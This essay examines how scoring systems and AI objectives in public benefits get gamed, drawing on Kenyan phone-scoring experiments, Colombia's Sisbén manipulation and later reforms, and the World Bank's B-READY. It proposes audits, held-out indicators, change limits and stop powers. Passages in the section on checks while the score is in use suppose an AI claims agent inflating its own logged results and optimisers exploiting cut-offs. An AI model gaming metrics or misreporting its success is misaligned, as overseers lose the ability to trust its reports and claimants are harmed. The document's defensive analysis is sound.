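Builders normally choose indicators by asking how well each one reflects the goal. Once the score has consequences, it also matters how cheaply someone can move an indicator without improving anything. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, combine both questions in one calculation. In their model, changing a behaviour costs a person more the further they move it from its natural level. If the score gives the behaviour a weight of β, the person shifts it by

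βγ/α,

where α is the cost of changing that behaviour and γ is the person's gaming ability. Standard statistical methods find the weights that predict best when nobody is trying to influence the score. This method finds the weights that predict best after everyone has responded to them.

Gaming makes the score's predictions less accurate because gaming ability varies, so the score partly measures that ability. If everyone had the same ability, all the scores would shift equally and the builder could subtract the shift.

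Take a single indicator whose best weight without gaming would be 1. Let k be the variance of the shifts people would make at that weight, divided by the variance of their natural levels, and assume that gaming ability is unrelated to those levels. In units of the natural variance, the model then implies an added error of

(1 − β)² + kβ⁴.

The first term is the loss from underusing a good indicator, and the second is the damage from gaming.

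| k | Best weight | Added error at the best weight | Added error at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (hard to move) | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 10 (easy to move) | 0.32 | 0.57 | 10 |

Dropping the indicator would add an error of 1, so even an easily gamed indicator deserves some weight here. Builders who worry about gaming often remove such indicators instead.

The method suits scores that predict something about a person, such as poverty. It is less suitable for an AI system's objective, where the weights are supposed to express trade-off rates that people chose. If an agency halves the weight on claimants' satisfaction because surveys are easy to manipulate, the system will also give half as much weight to real dissatisfaction. For an objective, improving the survey or forbidding the manipulation is usually better. The model also leaves out behaviour that improves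 the outcome itself, such as adding staff to shorten a queue.

An agency can still borrow the idea of measuring how easily each indicator moves. Before launch, it could instruct an AI agent to raise one indicator at a time in a simulator, and have caseworkers examine how the agent did it.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method with 1,557 adults in Nairobi who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. Kenyan lenders use similar data to set credit limits, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits.

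In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally behaved. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen participants money for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent, up to 250 shillings. Their responses gave an estimate of how hard each behaviour was to change. Outgoing calls were estimated to be about 17 times as hard to change as outgoing texts.

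Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) for using their phones in ways that made them look like, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard scoring rule or their own, and either showed participants the rule or hid it. The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The new rule kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents and added a deduction for evening texts.

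The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Standard rule | Manipulation-proof rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could not see the rule | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Participants could see the rule | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Showing people the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When people could see the new rule, its error was only 8% higher than the standard rule's error when hidden.

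The results are useful, but neither rule was accurate. The average payment was about 3 dollars, less than the typical error, and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The new rule also did slightly better when nobody could see it, perhaps because smaller weights are less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. This difference could account for up to a third of its advantage when the rules were visible. The comparison of visible rules is based on 468 weekly observations.

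Few agencies could afford such an experiment, so the researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to guess how participants would respond. The costs implied by their guesses were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. An agency could probably get a decent ranking of its indicators from experienced caseworkers, as long as it didn't take the numbers literally.

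Two easier defences are less reliable than they look. One is to add indicators, so that gaming any single one achieves less. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Niehaus and others, which found that using more poverty indicators can make targeting worse when officials are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. The other is to recalculate the weights whenever people learn to game them. In a simulation designed to show how this can fail, the agency announced more than a thousand successive rules before it came close to the one the new method found immediately.

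### Softening the cut-off

Suppose everyone with a poverty score of 47 or less receives a benefit worth 100 a month. Someone at 47.5 gains 100 by lowering their score one point, while someone at 50 gains nothing from the same change. If the benefit instead falls steadily from 100 at a score of 42 to zero at 52, one point is worth only 10 to anyone in that range. Paying an official to change a single answer would then be much less attractive.

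A gradual scale does little against people who are willing to change many answers. In the Colombian municipality that gave some 45,000 people the same score of 31, all of them would still have received the full amount under a gradual scale. Such a scale also gives more people a small reason to cheat and removes the sharp break that exposed the original manipulation, so an agency that adopts one needs better audits.

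Some benefits, such as a place in a care home, cannot be split. The agency could hold a lottery for people near the cut-off, with better odds for those in greater need, but some laws fix the cut-off or require officials to treat similar cases alike. The agency could also give each programme its own cut-off, as Colombia did in 2011, so that crossing any one of them brings a smaller benefit.

### Colombia's later versions of Sisbén

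Manipulation of the original score led to a long series of repairs. CONPES's *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy document from a council of Colombian ministers, describes the second and third versions and the plans for a fourth.

| Version | In use from | Main defence against gaming | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
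| Sisbén II | 2005 | Hidden formula, one national database | People asked for a lower official class for their homes |
| Sisbén III | 2011 | Removal of that class, separate cut-offs | Local staff and residents learned which changes lowered a score |
| Sisbén IV | 2021 | Central calculation, checks against other records, sanctions | Critics objected to treating poor people as suspects |
| Universal income register | Transition during 2026 | Data from 47 public bodies | Too early to judge |

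Under Sisbén III, people could learn the formula even if the government did not publish it, because municipalities could calculate a preliminary score before sending their data to the National Planning Department. Staff could change an answer, look at the result and try again. In one case that CONPES describes, a family's score fell from 12 to 5.1 after the family reported moving from a house to a single room, with nothing else changed.

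The database as a whole looked suspicious too. One category of housing covered no more than 7% of people in household surveys but 24% to 43% in Sisbén, depending on the area. The number of people scoring under 30, low enough to qualify for nearly every national programme, grew by 13% a year, while the whole database grew by 4.4%. Some of this could be innocent, since the surveys cover everyone and poor people have more reason to register with Sisbén, but it is hard to explain that way why a housing category would be three to six times as common as in the surveys.

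Honest information also went out of date. By August 2016, 74% of the people in the database had records from 2009 to 2011. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) blames the high cost of collecting data. CONPES adds that people feared losing benefits if they reported an improvement. A family that has become less poor in the past five years gets the same advantage from an outdated record as another family gets by lying.

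The plan for Sisbén IV moved all calculations to a national database, checked answers against other public records, and provided for unannounced visits and penalties. Its budget was about 133 billion pesos, nearly half of it from local governments. The new version took effect in March 2021, according to the planning department (DNP, 2021). It sorts households into four groups, from extreme poverty to neither poor nor vulnerable, with 51 subgroups. But municipalities still collect the answers. The central database can stop a clerk from adjusting answers to get a desired score, but a false answer at the interview goes undetected unless another record contradicts it.

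The checks also harm honest people. A family can lose its benefit because its employment record is out of date. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, argues that the checks stigmatise poor people as fraudsters, and wants everyone to be able to correct their data without bureaucratic obstacles.

Colombia is replacing Sisbén with a register based on people's actual incomes. The change began in Bogotá on 1 July 2026 (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026, *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*), and a public access point opened on 1 August (El Universal, 2026, *Sisbén evoluciona al RUI*). The transition was still under way in October (Ojeda, 2026, *Sisbén*). Official records are harder to falsify than answers to a door-to-door survey, but people can keep income out of them by working for cash.

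After two decades of defences against people who should not qualify, the older problem of missing people in need remains. *Sisbén* (Rodríguez Rincón, December 2026) reported on an Amnesty International analysis of why two cash programmes fail to reach many people who could receive the money, and of the algorithm's part in this.

### Publishing the formula or hiding it

The case for secrecy is that people cannot game a score they don't understand. The Colombian manipulation increased sharply after officials learned the weights. In Kenya, participants who had to guess how high earners use their phones often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

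Hidden formulas tend to become known, though, and to insiders first. Colombian municipal staff could work out the formula by experiment, which a family without a contact in the office could not do. An AI system that trains on a score also learns by trying things and seeing how the score changes, so hiding the formula from it achieves very little.

There is also a legal argument for openness. Björkegren and colleagues point to the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. People can hardly contest a decision if they don't know what counted against them. Outside researchers could audit California's pollution score only because the state had published its data and method.

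The CONPES document charts the weights of all 27 variables in Sisbén III but labels them only as "Health 1", "Education 1" and so on. Readers can see that eight variables carry more than half the weight, but they can't tell whether that much weight is justified because they don't know what those variables are.

A public agency should normally publish the indicators, goalposts, weights and type of average. The Kenyan result suggests that a builder who plans for openness from the start can limit its drawbacks, although one experiment with small payments can't establish that this would hold for a national benefit. The agency should keep secret which cases it will audit and when.

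### Decision rules instead of weights

A published formula can still be hard to understand. In *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules*, Corrente, Greco and colleagues (2025) propose replacing weighted sums with if-then rules written in words. One rule rates a country as having medium human development or better if its adults average at least 11 years of schooling and its income per person is at least 3,200 dollars. An algorithm derives such rules from cases that someone has already classified.

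They demonstrate this on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use after brain injuries. It adds points for opening the eyes (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6). A total of 13 or more means a mild injury, 9 to 12 a moderate one, and 8 or less a severe one. From 21 invented patients, the algorithm found seven rules that reproduce every classification. One rule classes an injury as mild whenever the patient's speech is "oriented", the highest level.

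That rule is easy to read, but it is wrong for some patients who were not among the algorithm's examples. A patient with 2 points for eyes, 5 for speech and 5 for movement has a total of 12, which is moderate on the scale, but the rule classifies the patient as mild. More examples would probably remove this error but add more rules. Corrente and colleagues accept that there may be many rules, and suggest showing each person only the ones that apply to them.

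"You were refused because your income is above this amount" is much more useful to a claimant than a score of 48.2. But every such rule creates a sharp cut-off, and an optimiser will move a case just past it and stop. Rules therefore suit eligibility decisions and hard limits better than they suit objectives meant to reward gradual improvement.

### Checks while the score is in use

Whoever gains from a score should not be the only one supplying its data. If an AI agent handles claims, the agency should calculate waiting times from the dates when claimants applied and received money, not from the agent's own log. This costs more, and it doesn't help when the independent source is slow or incomplete.

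Audits should include cases chosen at random from all records. The plan for Sisbén IV called for random visits, but only among households with inconsistent records or complaints against them. Such visits catch crude fraud but can't show how common fraud is among households whose false answers are consistent. A random sample can be small if the problem is common. When 2% of records are false, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. When one record in a thousand is false, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. Because random checks can easily miss rare but extreme errors, there should also be a limit on how much any single case can add to the score.

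The agency should also keep some indicators out of the objective and use them only for checking. The benefits office whose intimidating letter shortened the queue would have looked successful on waiting times, errors and satisfaction. A separate count of people who started an application but did not finish it would have exposed the problem. Colombia's household surveys provided this kind of check on Sisbén by showing how few people actually lived in the suspicious housing category.

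A held-out indicator loses its value if the agency keeps adjusting the objective until that indicator looks good, because the system is then optimising it indirectly. The agency can reduce this risk by holding out several indicators, changing them from time to time, and having a team other than the system's builders review them.

Limits on how far the system may depart from established practice give people time to notice what these checks reveal. In the policy simulations described earlier, such limits prevented disaster, but in one simulation they also prevented most of the possible gain. An agency might require approval before any office's refusal rate moves by more than two percentage points in a month. It should set limits on outcomes as well as actions, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

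Finally, a named official needs the power to stop the system without asking its supplier or the manager whose results depend on it. That power is of little use if the agency has dismissed everyone who knows how to do the work without the system. Keeping the old procedure usable is expensive and looks wasteful while nothing is going wrong.

### The World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*

After a scandal, the World Bank built several of these safeguards into B-READY. It publishes the detailed data and combines specialists' answers with surveys of firms, whose experiences a government can't change just by changing a law. It scores each economy on separate topics and on three broader pillars but gives no overall rank. The first edition, in October 2024, covered 50 economies, and the second, B-READY 2025, covered 101.

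Without an overall rank, a president can no longer order a government to reach 20th place, but ministers can still chase a topic score and newspapers can average the topic scores themselves. Publishing the data helps outsiders find arithmetic errors and unexplained changes. It helps less when an official chooses the more flattering of two defensible answers, which was part of the problem with China's data. Giving staff a safe way to report pressure protects better against that kind of choice.

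Including surveys of firms in the score has a drawback too. Researchers once used such surveys as an independent check on *Doing Business*. Similar surveys now count towards the B-READY score, so they can't serve as an independent check on it.

### Changing the formula

Every score needs revision, which gives people a chance to rig it. The staff who run the system should be able to propose new weights but not approve them. A body that answers to the public should approve them, after it has seen how they would change the system's decisions and the people affected have had enough notice to object. An emergency change should expire by default, as the new weights in the lung score will unless the transplant network's board acts.

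Waiting too long to revise a score also does damage. Colombian law requires the planning department to set the criteria every three years, but Sisbén III, whose weights were based on the 2005 census, lasted more than nine. CONPES estimated that its inclusion error, from people who were not poor but scored low enough to qualify, rose from 46.7% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2015, and named the old weights as a possible cause.

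Changing a score's formula breaks comparisons over time. Alcaldía de Cúcuta's *Sisben Abece* (2025), a city government's guide for residents, warns against matching an old Sisbén III score, such as 30 points, to a Sisbén IV group. Agencies can preserve comparisons by calculating both versions on the same data for a while. The Colombian plan included updated Sisbén III scores for the transition. Suppose a benefits office scored 0.62 last year under the old formula and 0.70 this year under the new one. If the old formula gives 0.60 on this year's data, the service got slightly worse, and the whole apparent improvement comes from the new formula.

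An AI system needs the same treatment when its model changes, even if the formula stays fixed. The agency can run the old and new models on the same cases before switching. If it changes the model and the weights on the same day, it will have trouble telling which change caused a new problem.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who gets essential benefits. Developers must document what such a system is designed to optimise and why they made the main design choices, and overseers must be able to interrupt it. Public bodies that use such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

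Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers federal decisions about individuals. Before launching a system, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the result. It must also explain decisions to the people affected, and a person must make the final decision when the effects are serious.

The AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a plain points formula like the first Sisbén would probably fall outside it, but the Canadian directive includes rule-based systems. Neither is designed for a system that only divides a budget between regions or services, even though that system's objective could affect more people than any individual decision.

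Both laws affect the choice of objective only indirectly. They can require an agency to write the objective down, examine its effects and explain the results. Neither specifies how many days of waiting a wrongful refusal is worth, or who should decide. A legislature could fill part of this gap by requiring agencies to publish their trade-off rates in natural units and name the official who approved them.

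### A checklist for agencies

| Step | What the agency does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Test the indicators | Has people or a test agent try to raise each one alone | The indicator rises and nobody can name a claimant who is better off |
| Set the weights | Lowers easily gamed weights in predictions, but keeps chosen trade-off rates in objectives | The system neglects something important because it was hard to measure |
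| Soften cut-offs | Phases benefits out gradually where the law allows | Cases crowd just inside the line |
| Disclose | Publishes the formula and keeps audit plans secret | Insiders know what raises a score and claimants don't |
| Collect data | Uses a source with no stake in the result | The system's own log is the only evidence of its success |
| Audit | Checks random cases as well as suspicious ones | Every audited case is one that a computer flagged |
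| Hold indicators back | Gives them to a separate team | The score rises while unfinished applications or successful appeals also rise |
| Limit change | Caps monthly movement in outcomes | Refusals reach a level nobody has seen before, one small step at a time |
| Keep a way to stop | Names an official and maintains the old procedure | The official can switch the system off but nobody can do its work |
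| Revise | Runs old and new versions on the same data | Performance jumps on the day the formula changes |
| Answer for the objective | Records who approved each trade-off rate, and why | Officials can explain the formula but not who chose it |
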